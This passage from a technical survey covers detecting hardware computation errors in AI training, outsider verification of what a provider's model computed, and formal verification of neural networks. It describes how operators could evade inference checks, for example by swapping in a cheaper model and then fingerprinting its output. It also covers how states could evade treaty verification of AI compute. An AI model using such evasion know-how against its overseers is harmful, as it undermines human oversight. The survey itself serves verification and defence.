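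Some errors cancel in the sums. Every entry of the matrix [[27, 14], [35, 58]] is wrong, yet all its row and column sums are right. This can happen only if every affected row and column contains at least two wrong entries, which requires at least four in total. In exact arithmetic, the test therefore always catches one, two or three wrong entries.

The test works only if A and B are correct. If a fault changes A in memory before the multiplication, the product and the check both use the wrong A, so the check passes. The test also covers only operations that preserve addition, such as matrix products. Among the 23 ByteDance GPUs, the first wrong result came from an ordinary matrix product in only about 17% of cases. Ma and colleagues tried checksum tests on their faulty machines with little success, and Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that those faults lay outside the matrix units.

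Attention has a sum that can be checked, because the weights in each of its averages add up to 1. In the backward pass, the same weights distribute the gradient for the averages among the original values, so both sets of gradients must have the same total. Lei and colleagues check these totals, which also catches many errors in the scores and weights computed earlier.

### Freivalds' random check

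The row-sum test multiplies both sides by a column of ones. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed using a random column r instead, where each entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The check calculates Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr.

Let D be the difference between C and the true product, and suppose that some row of D has a nonzero entry d in position j. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. If all the random bits except the one in position j are fixed, changing that bit from 0 to 1 changes that row's entry in Dr by d, so at most one of the two values can make the entry zero. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 1/2, whatever the errors are.

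The matrix [[27, 14], [35, 58]] reaches this limit. Its errors are [[8, −8], [−8, 8]], which cancel when r is (0, 0) or (1, 1) but not when r is (1, 0) or (0, 1). A check with the column of ones always misses these errors, but checks with k independent random columns all miss them with probability 1/2ᵏ.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking the result once with a random vector takes about 50 million. Twenty checks take about 1.5% as many multiplications as the product and miss a given error at most once in a million times. The randomness matters most when someone, such as a dishonest operator, could choose errors that cancel in the check. Errors from a hardware defect are unlikely to cancel, so a column of ones usually works well instead of a random vector.

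### Rounding and the tolerance

When the arithmetic involves rounding, the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip, because they add the numbers in different orders. The check therefore needs a tolerance, and it can miss errors smaller than that tolerance.

Suppose one row of C has 4,096 entries, all between 256 and 512, stored in bfloat16. Rounding to the nearest even number changes each entry by up to 1. These rounding errors partly cancel, but they typically add up to about 37, which would hide a fault that changes one entry by 8.

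Lei and colleagues therefore add up the entries inside the kernel, while the matrix unit's results are still in 32 bits. In a test, these sums caught 98% of injected errors the size of ordinary 32-bit rounding noise. Sums of the bfloat16 results caught none of these errors, and caught nearly all injected errors only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

Freivalds' argument still works for large errors. Let t be a tolerance that rounding can never exceed. The check can miss a fault only if the fault's contribution to the comparison lies between −2t and 2t. If the fault changed some entry by more than 4t, flipping that entry's random bit changes the contribution by more than 4t, so at most one of the bit's two values can lead to a miss. Errors above 4t therefore go undetected at most half the time, as before, but smaller errors have no such guarantee.

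Choosing t is difficult because it requires a proven rounding bound for the particular matrix unit, and a worst-case bound is far looser than typical noise. In the bfloat16 example, the worst case is 4,096, over a hundred times the typical value. ByteDance's system, AEGIS, instead sets its tolerance from recently measured differences. It doubles the tolerance after an alarm and lowers it after a period without alarms. This method catches much smaller errors but has no proven bound.

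### What the other checks cost

The safest general method is to run everything on two chips and compare the results. Tung and colleagues say this doubles the computation, or triples it if the system must also decide by majority which result is right. Methods that need less computation repeat selected calculations, compare some of the work across machines, check for unusual parameter updates, or test the chips from time to time. In the table, SCOUT is the system from Wang's *SCOUT* (2026), and SDCHunter is the one Zheng and colleagues built.

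| Method | Extra running time | Measured coverage | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on two chips | About 100% | None needed: any difference shows | The chips don't make the same error |
| AEGIS: checksums and repeated work | 0.86% with sampling, up to 2.6% without | 8 of 8 known faulty machines, in ten runs each | A repeat gives a different result |
| TrainSDC: selective recomputation | 1.65% and 6.76% on two models | 71% and 63% of faults injected in the forward pass | The fault is gone the second time |
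| Update-size alarm | About 1% | Kept the loss normal under injected faults | The fault is gone the second time |
| SDCHunter: comparison across workers | Under 4% | 91% of injected faults | At least one copy is healthy |
| SCOUT: majority vote across workers | 0.3%, by estimate | Depends on the layers and inputs it repeats | Most copies are healthy |
| Stand-alone chip tests | Hours per test | 20–30% of 40 defective GPUs | The defect appears during the test |

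### Why recomputing on the same chip can fail

Suppose the lowest output wire of an adder is stuck at 0. The adder returns 4 for 2 + 3, and it returns 4 again when the program repeats the sum, so comparing the two results does not reveal the error. The checksum test is more likely to catch this defect, because A(B1) is a different calculation with different numbers, and the defect is unlikely to corrupt both sides in the same way.

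Mitra and colleagues argue that repeating a calculation on a complex chip is unlikely to reproduce the same error, because the internal conditions are rarely exactly the same. Results from Lei and colleagues support this. They used a faulty GPU to train a small model 50 times under identical settings, and it went wrong only once. All the incidents they observed were similarly irregular.

AEGIS would have had trouble finding defects that always give the same wrong answer, though. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them in the backward pass. AEGIS compares the two versions, and this comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. A consistent defect would produce the same error in both versions, so they would match. When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS repeats the calculation before reporting a fault, apparently on the same GPU, since it reuses the model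 weights stored there. With a consistent defect, the repeat would give the same wrong answer, and the error would look like rounding noise.

Zheng and colleagues instead compared GPUs with healthy ones, and some of the GPUs they tested gave wrong results in every replay. Chips this bad are also the easiest for ordinary tests to find, and ByteDance screens its GPUs before training, so few may get through. A second run on another chip, or on different circuits of the same chip, would remove the doubt.

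To save memory, AEGIS compares fingerprints of the results, made by combining all the numbers with bitwise exclusive or. Each bit of the fingerprint shows whether the count of 1s in that bit position is odd or even. If a defect flips the same bit in two numbers, or in four neighbouring ones, the fingerprint does not change. This can happen in practice because errors can follow regular patterns. TrainSDC adds a second fingerprint that also depends on each number's place among the results, which makes such missed errors much less likely.

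### Recomputing only what matters

TrainSDC recomputes only the queries and keys, where errors do lasting harm without causing a large spike. Elsewhere in the forward pass, it measures how much the numbers grow across certain layers and compares this growth between workers. If either check fails, it repeats the whole training step.

Its detection rate depends heavily on how many numbers a fault corrupts. With 100,000 corrupted numbers, it caught 86% of the forward-pass faults on one model and 78% on the other. With ten, it caught only 43% and 41%. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps.

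Training still ended very close to a fault-free run, partly because TrainSDC also limits the damage from errors it never detects. It multiplies all the gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and divides them by the same factor before the update. In bfloat16, a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent code 107, or 01101011 in binary. If a fault flips the bit worth 16 from 0 to 1, the gradient becomes 65,536 times too large. After the multiplication, the code is 122, or 01111010, and that bit is already 1. Flipping it then makes the gradient 65,536 times too small, which does little harm. A flip of the top bit would still produce an enormous number.

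When each fault corrupted ten numbers, the multiplication alone removed over 90% of the lasting change in the loss on both models. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault, it was not enough, and training produced infinite values.

Xia and colleagues modeled only transient faults, which occur once and disappear, and switched off the injection whenever TrainSDC repeated a step. Their results therefore don't show how TrainSDC would perform with permanent defects, the kind that caused all the ByteDance incidents.

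### Comparing workers

Large training jobs run many copies of the model on different data and average their gradients at each step. If one copy's gradient is wrong, the error enters the average and every copy applies it, so comparing the updated parameters doesn't reveal the error. To catch it by comparison, the system has to run copies on the same data and compare their results before averaging.

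SDCHunter starts when something looks wrong, such as a spike in the loss. It goes back to a saved state, splits the cluster into two halves, and has both repeat the last steps on identical data. It then compares hashes (short fingerprints) of the numbers passed between stages of the model. If the halves disagree and there is no majority, it uses a third copy on healthy machines to determine which result is correct. The job can then continue without the suspicious machines while SDCHunter searches them layer by layer for the first wrong result.

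This only works if healthy chips produce bit-identical results, so the reduction order and all random choices have to be fixed. Zheng and colleagues report that fixing them changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. That is far less than the slowdowns from deterministic kernels in language-model services, perhaps because a training job, unlike a service, can keep its batch sizes constant.

SDCHunter found 40 defective GPUs in production. Zheng and colleagues report that it covered 100% of these, but because SDCHunter itself found them, the figure is little evidence of how many it missed. It runs only after a visible symptom appears, so it would miss faults that leave the loss curve looking normal.

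SCOUT checks continuously instead. Periodically, all the workers that hold the same part of the model repeat one layer on the same input and compare 64-bit hashes of the results. SCOUT treats a worker that differs from the majority as suspect. With only two workers, it can detect a disagreement but can't identify which one is wrong, and it would accept an error that most of the workers share. The estimate of 0.3% assumes a model with 50 layers, where SCOUT repeats one layer on three versions of the input every 20 steps, which gives 3/(20 × 50) = 0.003. The versions can include the input multiplied by 0.1 and by 10, since some defects affect only certain ranges of numbers.

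Monitoring can make faults harder to catch and can slow training. When Zheng and colleagues recorded intermediate results in detail on two faulty GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the recording changed the timing. Checking the output of every kernel also made training nearly eight times slower.

### Alarms on the size of updates

Altenbernd and colleagues watch the size of each parameter update. Their monitor compares the change in this size since the last step with μ, the average change early in training. It raises an alarm if

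change in update size > μ / (0.05 × √G),

where G is the increase in the overall size of the gradient. If the gradient has grown by 1, the update size must change by 20 times the usual amount to trigger the alarm. If the gradient has grown by 100, twice the usual amount is enough. The monitor then repeats the step.

On the smallest model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and the monitor brought it back to 3.50. It produced no false alarms in the fault-free runs. However, the faults were chosen to have a large effect, the experiments used a single GPU, and no faults were injected during the repeated steps. The monitor checks for sudden jumps, so there is no reason to expect it to catch slow drift.

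Simpler alarms do worse. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, monitoring the loss caught 16% of the injected faults, on average 127 steps late, and monitoring the size of the gradient caught 17%.

### Testing chips between jobs

A periodic test runs inputs with known answers, so it can find a permanent defect that gives the same wrong result every time. But it finds only defects that appear during the test. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed on every replay, while others failed as rarely as once in a hundred million replays, which a test of a few hours will rarely catch. In the study by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's diagnostic suite found two of eight faulty machines. Another ByteDance team reported a detection rate of about 70%, but the eight machines had already passed a strict screening that removed those with easily detected faults.

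A clean test result can also be temporary. One faulty GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

On one Google platform, a few days of testing before use found 12% of the defective machines, and later tests found another 29%. Signs such as repeated crashes on the same processor core revealed almost half, and checks that programmers had built into their software caught the last 10%.

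Some newer chips can test their own circuits while other work continues, using stored patterns that the operator can update. Mitra and colleagues cite a 3% performance loss for one such design. They consider the approach promising, but nobody yet knows which patterns and voltages would expose the defects that factory tests miss.

### Proven bounds and measured rates

Only a few of these methods have a provable detection bound. Row and column sums catch up to three wrong entries in exact arithmetic, and Freivalds' check misses any given error at most half the time. A full comparison between two chips catches every error unless both make it. If most workers are healthy, a majority vote finds every faulty one, except in the rare cases where different results have the same hash. These bounds apply only to the calculations the system checks.

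Checking only a sample of the work catches far fewer errors. The median defective accelerator in Google's study made one error per 1,100 hours of checked time. If its errors were spread evenly, a monitor that checked 1% of the work would take about 12 years of running time, on average, to detect one. Sampling is therefore better for finding the worst chips in a large cluster than for protecting a particular result.

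The evidence for TrainSDC and the update-size alarm comes entirely from injected faults. SDCHunter's 91% does too, though SDCHunter has also found real faults. These percentages depend on which errors the researchers injected. TrainSDC's tests flipped four random bits in randomly chosen numbers, and the alarm's tests flipped a fixed exponent bit. In NVIDIA's simulation, half of the wrong values were zeros, and the rest mostly had several wrong bits and followed regular patterns. Real defects could therefore escape more or less often than the percentages suggest. AEGIS has better evidence because it comes from real faulty machines, but eight machines are too few for a reliable detection rate.

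## Can an outsider check what a chip computed?

Checksums and repeated calculations protect an operator who wants correct results. A customer, an auditor or a treaty inspector has a harder problem, because the operator may be cheating. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company that sells access to a language model could save money without its customers noticing. The company could run a smaller model, store the weights in fewer bits, skip layers or drop the early part of a long conversation. Honest mistakes can look the same to an outsider. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, some of which reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in how the model used tools.

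Regulators also want to know how much a chip computed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that many AI rules apply above a certain amount of training computation, but that enforcement relies on developers' own reports.

### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which hardware and software it is running. It usually works like this:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
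2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the first piece of software before running it. Each piece then hashes the next. Changing a single bit of the software would change these measurements.
3. The outsider sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements.
4. The outsider checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with those of approved software. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement.

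The outsider can then encrypt data so that only the attested machine can read it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a plan to protect users' conversations in this way.

Attestation shows which software the machine loaded, but not that the software is correct. If Anthropic's servers had attested to the compiler and code behind the top-k bug, the attestation would have been valid and the word choices would still have been wrong. Attestation also identifies the model only if the software measures the weights as well as the code.

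As Song notes, attestation moves trust from the operator to the chip vendor's keys, firmware and protection against leaks. That may be acceptable to a customer, but rival states may not trust each other's suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems and adds that insecure chips may need replacing. Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated some attestation systems, and operators have physical access to their own machines.

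### Running the model again

Someone who has the same model can repeat the calculation. This takes less time than the original run because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time but can process a finished text all at once, often three to five times as fast according to Karvonen and colleagues. Even a correct rerun may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so the comparison needs a tolerance.

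*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint every 32 tokens, consisting of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and their positions. Large values vary least between chips because rounding most affects the small numbers left over when large ones cancel.

To save space, the provider stores a polynomial that passes through these points. If position 1 has the value 3 and position 2 has the value 5, the line 2x + 1 passes through both, so its two coefficients can replace the four original numbers. With 128 points and modular arithmetic, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes.

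The checker reruns the model and counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent. It rejects the result if more than 38 do, or if the mantissas differ by more than set limits. Across several GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model produced at least 125. For a 13-billion-parameter model, creating the fingerprint took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and the check took 81 milliseconds.

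TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose its thresholds using the same error statistics, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. They also report only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits).

A fingerprint also doesn't show that the advertised model wrote the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the advertised model over it once to get a valid fingerprint.

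DiFR closes this gap by checking the choice of tokens. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched.

Suppose the checker's totals are 5.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "dog" and 1.0 for "fish". If the provider chose "dog", its choice is 0.1 below the top total, a gap that rounding could explain, but if it chose "fish", the gap would be 4.2, which is too large for rounding to explain. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

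Karvonen and colleagues scored DiFR on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance. With 300 tokens, it scored above 0.999 at detecting a model reduced to 4 bits. Storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits is a smaller change, and detecting it typically took 1,000–5,000 tokens. A second version of DiFR compares compressed internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. Like TOPLOC, however, it cannot check how the provider chose the tokens.

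Mixed hardware weakens the test. When one model's honest runs came from several GPU set-ups, the basic score could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in randomness, but a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps could. If the checker knows which GPU the provider used, bit-exact models like the one by Badash and colleagues could remove the need for a tolerance in the matrix products.

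All these checks require the weights, the full text and, for DiFR, the seed. Song points out that customers of a company with secret weights have only the visible text. They would need an auditor whom both sides trust.

### Disputes over a single operation

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a client gives the same job to two providers. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee looks for the first operation on which the two disagree. The client can act as the referee because the work is light.

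For a training run of 8,000 steps, each provider might send hashes of its model at 20 evenly spaced points. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and both providers repeat only the 400 steps before it, again sending 20 hashes. They then repeat 20 steps, sending one hash per step. Finally, they repeat the disputed step and send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation. In total they repeat 421 steps, about 5% of the run. The referee then recomputes one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

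The client is guaranteed the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If both return the same wrong result, the client accepts it because there is no dispute. This could happen if the providers collude or are affected by the same fault, for example because both rent machines in the same data centre.

Verde also needs honest providers to produce results that are identical in every bit. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every GPU use the same reduction order. On NVIDIA A100s, it increased the running time of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 58% and that of an eight-billion-parameter model by 98%. The library currently works only in 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. It also depends on the hardware following IEEE 754, which most matrix units don't.

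### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the outsider needs neither the weights nor a second provider. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each answer. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an honest company should always be able to produce a proof, a false claim should pass with only negligible probability, and the proof should reveal nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. Checking the proof must also take much less work than repeating the calculation.

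Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a checker confirm a long sum without adding it up. Suppose a company has committed to a table of four numbers, with 3 and 1 in the first row and 4 and 1 in the second, and falsely claims that they add up to 10. The row totals, 4 and 5, are the values of the line 4 + x at x = 0 and x = 1. The checker asks the company for this line and tests whether its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. The true line's values add up to 9, so the company has to send a false line, such as 4 + 2x, to pass this test.

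The checker now picks a random x, say 7, where the false line gives 18 and the true line gives 11. The company must defend the 18 in a second round, which treats the columns the same way. At the end, the checker needs only one weighted combination of the four numbers, which the company must open from its commitment.

Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a false line passes a round only if the random x falls on that point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws x from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Checking a billion numbers takes only about 30 rounds. As in Freivalds' check, the company must not know the random choices in advance. In practice, the choices come from a hash of everything the company has sent so far, so anyone can check the proof later.

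This kind of proof would also expose a faulty chip, since a wrong product makes the claim false even if nobody meant to cheat. But it needs an exact definition of the right answer, and floating-point arithmetic doesn't provide one when the reduction order varies. Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve therefore prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the company has to serve that version. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token matched the 16-bit original's at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, scores on knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within 1.7 points of the original.

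| System | Largest or main result | Proving time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not hide the weights |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Checks one token per proof by default |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Adds up separate benchmarks, not a complete proof |
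| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds | Checks only a sample of the calculation |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model. The paper's own protocol commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but it opens only the values along a path through the network, so most of the calculation goes unchecked.

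*Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated proofs of inference as needing more research because their overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use at the frontier. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve less than two months later. Model size is no longer the obstacle, but overhead still is. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70–95 times. Sable takes 41–50 times as long as the calculation it proves and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

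Solberg reports that FlashProve's default proof covers only the most likely next token after a given text, whereas Sable's covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the stopping point. FlashProve hides the weights, but about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Anyone can recompute the commitment for such a model from its published weights. If the weights are secret, the commitment shows that the company used the same model each time, but someone still has to establish that it is the advertised one.

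Liang and colleagues adapt this approach to audits. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves how well the model did on them. The developer therefore cannot train the model on the questions or swap in a better-behaved model for the test.

Checking only a sample reduces the computation needed for a proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) used this approach on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in a single run. Song applies it to the floating-point calculation that the company serves, with a tolerance for rounding, and draws 105 random samples from each of three groups. If half of the calculation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a company that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of avoiding detection.

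However, just under half of the calculation can be wrong on every answer without breaking the guarantee. Lowering this limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the work.

### Power, traffic and delay

A company could prove how one model computed every answer while secretly training another model at the same site. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computation as a separate problem that requires an inspector to measure the hardware.

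A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second can do at most

10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹

operations in a day. If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 such chips would need almost 116 days to reach the limit. This bound limits the amount of work but not its kind, because the same operations could train a language model or forecast the weather. It also depends on the inspector knowing how many chips there are and how fast they run in their fastest number format.

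Power readings can tighten the bound. If the chip draws 1,000 watts at full speed, each operation takes 10⁻¹² joules. A meter reading of 12 kilowatt-hours for the day, half the maximum, would correspond to 4.32 × 10¹⁹ operations. But chips can often do more operations per joule at lower speeds, so a safe bound has to assume the best efficiency the chip can reach.

Even with a good bound, an operator can hide work, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the declared work accounts for 40% of the operations the chips could have done. The other 60% may be unused capacity or a secret training run. To tell which, the inspector has to know how efficiently the declared work could have run and how much power it should have drawn.

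Network bandwidth also limits what groups of chips can compute together. When copies of a 100-billion-parameter model exchange 16-bit gradients, each copy sends about 200 gigabytes per training step, which takes about 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second link. Slow links between groups of chips therefore make it hard to train one large model across them, although compression weakens this limit. An inspector could also record the traffic with a network tap and compare it with what the declared work should produce.

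The time a chip takes to answer a random challenge limits how far away it can be. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. An operator can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so a distant chip cannot appear to be nearby. However, the measurement locates the chip's secret key, so it fails if someone has copied the key to another device.

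### Assumptions, costs and missing pieces

| Method | What the outsider relies on | Main cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip maker and the chip's physical protection | Possibly new chips | Which software the machine loaded |
| TOPLOC and DiFR | A trusted copy of the model and honest runs for comparison | One fast rerun of the sampled text | Statistical evidence of which model ran |
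| Verde | At least one honest provider | Two full runs in slower arithmetic | The exact result |
| Full proof of inference | Cryptography and the program that checks the proof | About 40–95 times the original calculation | The exact result for a whole-number model |
| Physical measurement | The sensors and, for limits on work, the count of chips | Sensors, taps and trusted chips for analysis | Limits on the amount of work or the distance |

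A customer of an open model can use DiFR today. Proofs of inference offer the strongest guarantee when the weights are secret, but they take so much computation that they are probably practical only for occasional audits and valuable answers. An inspector needs to combine methods, because none covers both the declared work and everything else the chips might do.

Baker and colleagues conclude from existing research and 18 expert interviews that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical, and much of what they need does not yet exist:

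- Security features in chips need open, thoroughly vetted designs, and a way to check that a manufactured chip matches its design. Inspectors also need a method for identifying the work a chip did even if its code tries to disguise it.
- Network taps need suitable devices and small computing clusters that both sides trust. Nobody yet has a method for showing that a cluster's traffic came only from the declared work.
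- Power meters and similar sensors need tamper-proof enclosures and good predictions of what each kind of work should draw. They also need to be combined with partial reruns, for which inspectors must be able to spot code and data designed to fool them.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until this work makes substantial progress. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews. They need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep it secret.

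## What can be proved about a neural network?

Most proofs about what a network has learned leave out the hardware and treat the network as a mathematical function. They usually show that every input in one set produces an output in another set. A program called a verifier checks such claims. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the first set whose output falls outside the second), or no answer if it runs out of time.

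The most common property is local robustness, where the input set contains everything close to one example. A photograph in the standard collection CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number may stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the photograph has up to 3³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 1,466 digits. The network is robust at that photograph if it gives all these versions the same label.

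Other properties cover a whole region of inputs. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype that replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five actions (a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict"). The system recommends the action with the lowest score. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a bad input could lie between any two of them.

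### Exact solving

In these networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged (the active case) and turns a negative one into 0 (the inactive case). Without the ReLUs, a network would be a set of linear equations, which standard solvers handle quickly. Fixing the case for every ReLU also makes the network linear. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, has up to 2³⁰⁰.

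Two neurons are enough to compare the methods. Take

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

This is the absolute value of x, so y lies between 0 and 1. To prove that y is always below 1.5, an exact solver looks for a counterexample in each of the four combinations. If only the first ReLU is active, y = x, and if only the second is active, y = −x; in both cases y is at most 1. If both are active or both are inactive, x and y must both be 0, which leaves no counterexample in any of the four.

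Reluplex tries to avoid listing the combinations. It starts from a guess, repairs broken constraints one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if it keeps needing repair. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the same two neurons, asking whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1:

1. All values start at 0. The output y is too low, so the method raises it to 0.5.
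2. Now y no longer equals the sum of the two ReLUs, so the method raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
3. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the method raises it to 0.5 as well.
4. This forces x to be 0.5 and the second ReLU's input to be −0.5, which gives an output of 0. Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

Reluplex proved for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks that "clear of conflict" never scores badly when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The proofs took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million case splits. Reluplex timed out on the other four networks.

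A related property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring action in such situations, was false for 35 networks. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and this was later judged acceptable, so the solver had found a fault in the specification rather than in the networks.

### Interval bounds

Bound propagation replaces the search with a calculation. It computes limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer, for the whole input set. In the simplest form, these limits are a lowest and a highest value. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so adding the limits puts their sum, y, between 0 and 2.

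These limits are sound, since y never leaves them, but they are too wide to prove that y is below 1.5. The calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same x and cannot both return 1 at once. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer. But the calculation is fast, taking only a few times as long as running the network.

### Linear bounds

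Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For z between −1 and 1, it is (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

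The x cancels, so the bound is exact and proves the property at once. Choosing α = 0 for both neurons gives the exact lower limit, 0.

Linear bounds are not always this good. Suppose two separate neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but the best upper bound from the lines is

(x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2.

The method has to use an upper line for the neuron it adds and a lower line for the one it subtracts, and there is a gap between the lines.

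### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part. Splitting the first example at zero makes even interval bounds exact. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. In the negative half, the two ReLUs swap roles and y has the same limits. This is the true range of y, and it proves that y is below 1.5. The split also fixes the second example, because it leaves no gap between the lines in either half.

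Branch and bound repeats this as needed. It discards every part whose bounds prove the property, searches the others for counterexamples, and splits those that are still undecided. A verifier can split the range of an input, which works well when there are few inputs, or split a neuron into its active and inactive cases. For ReLU networks the method can be complete, because after enough splits every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive and a linear solver can decide the remaining cases.

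The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines all of this. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier adjusts to tighten the bounds, and the β refers to how it includes the conditions from earlier splits in those bounds. It runs on GPUs, so it usually relies on the same kind of chip as the network it checks.

### Why some networks must be hard

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is therefore in the same complexity class as 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has three alternatives, such as "a, or not b, or c".

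If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the example clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network with one such neuron for each clause can compute y₁ as 1 minus the sum of their outputs, so y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output, y₂, to exclude them. For each variable x, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, and y₂ is the sum of these terms. Some input then gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the clauses can all hold. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP quickly. The verification problem is itself in NP, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once.

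Unless P = NP, then, no complete verifier can be fast on every network. This result doesn't establish how hard any particular network is to verify, and it doesn't rule out fast methods that sometimes give no answer, such as linear bounds. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers settled all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Much larger problems of the same kind could still be too hard for every tool.

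### Results from the verification competition

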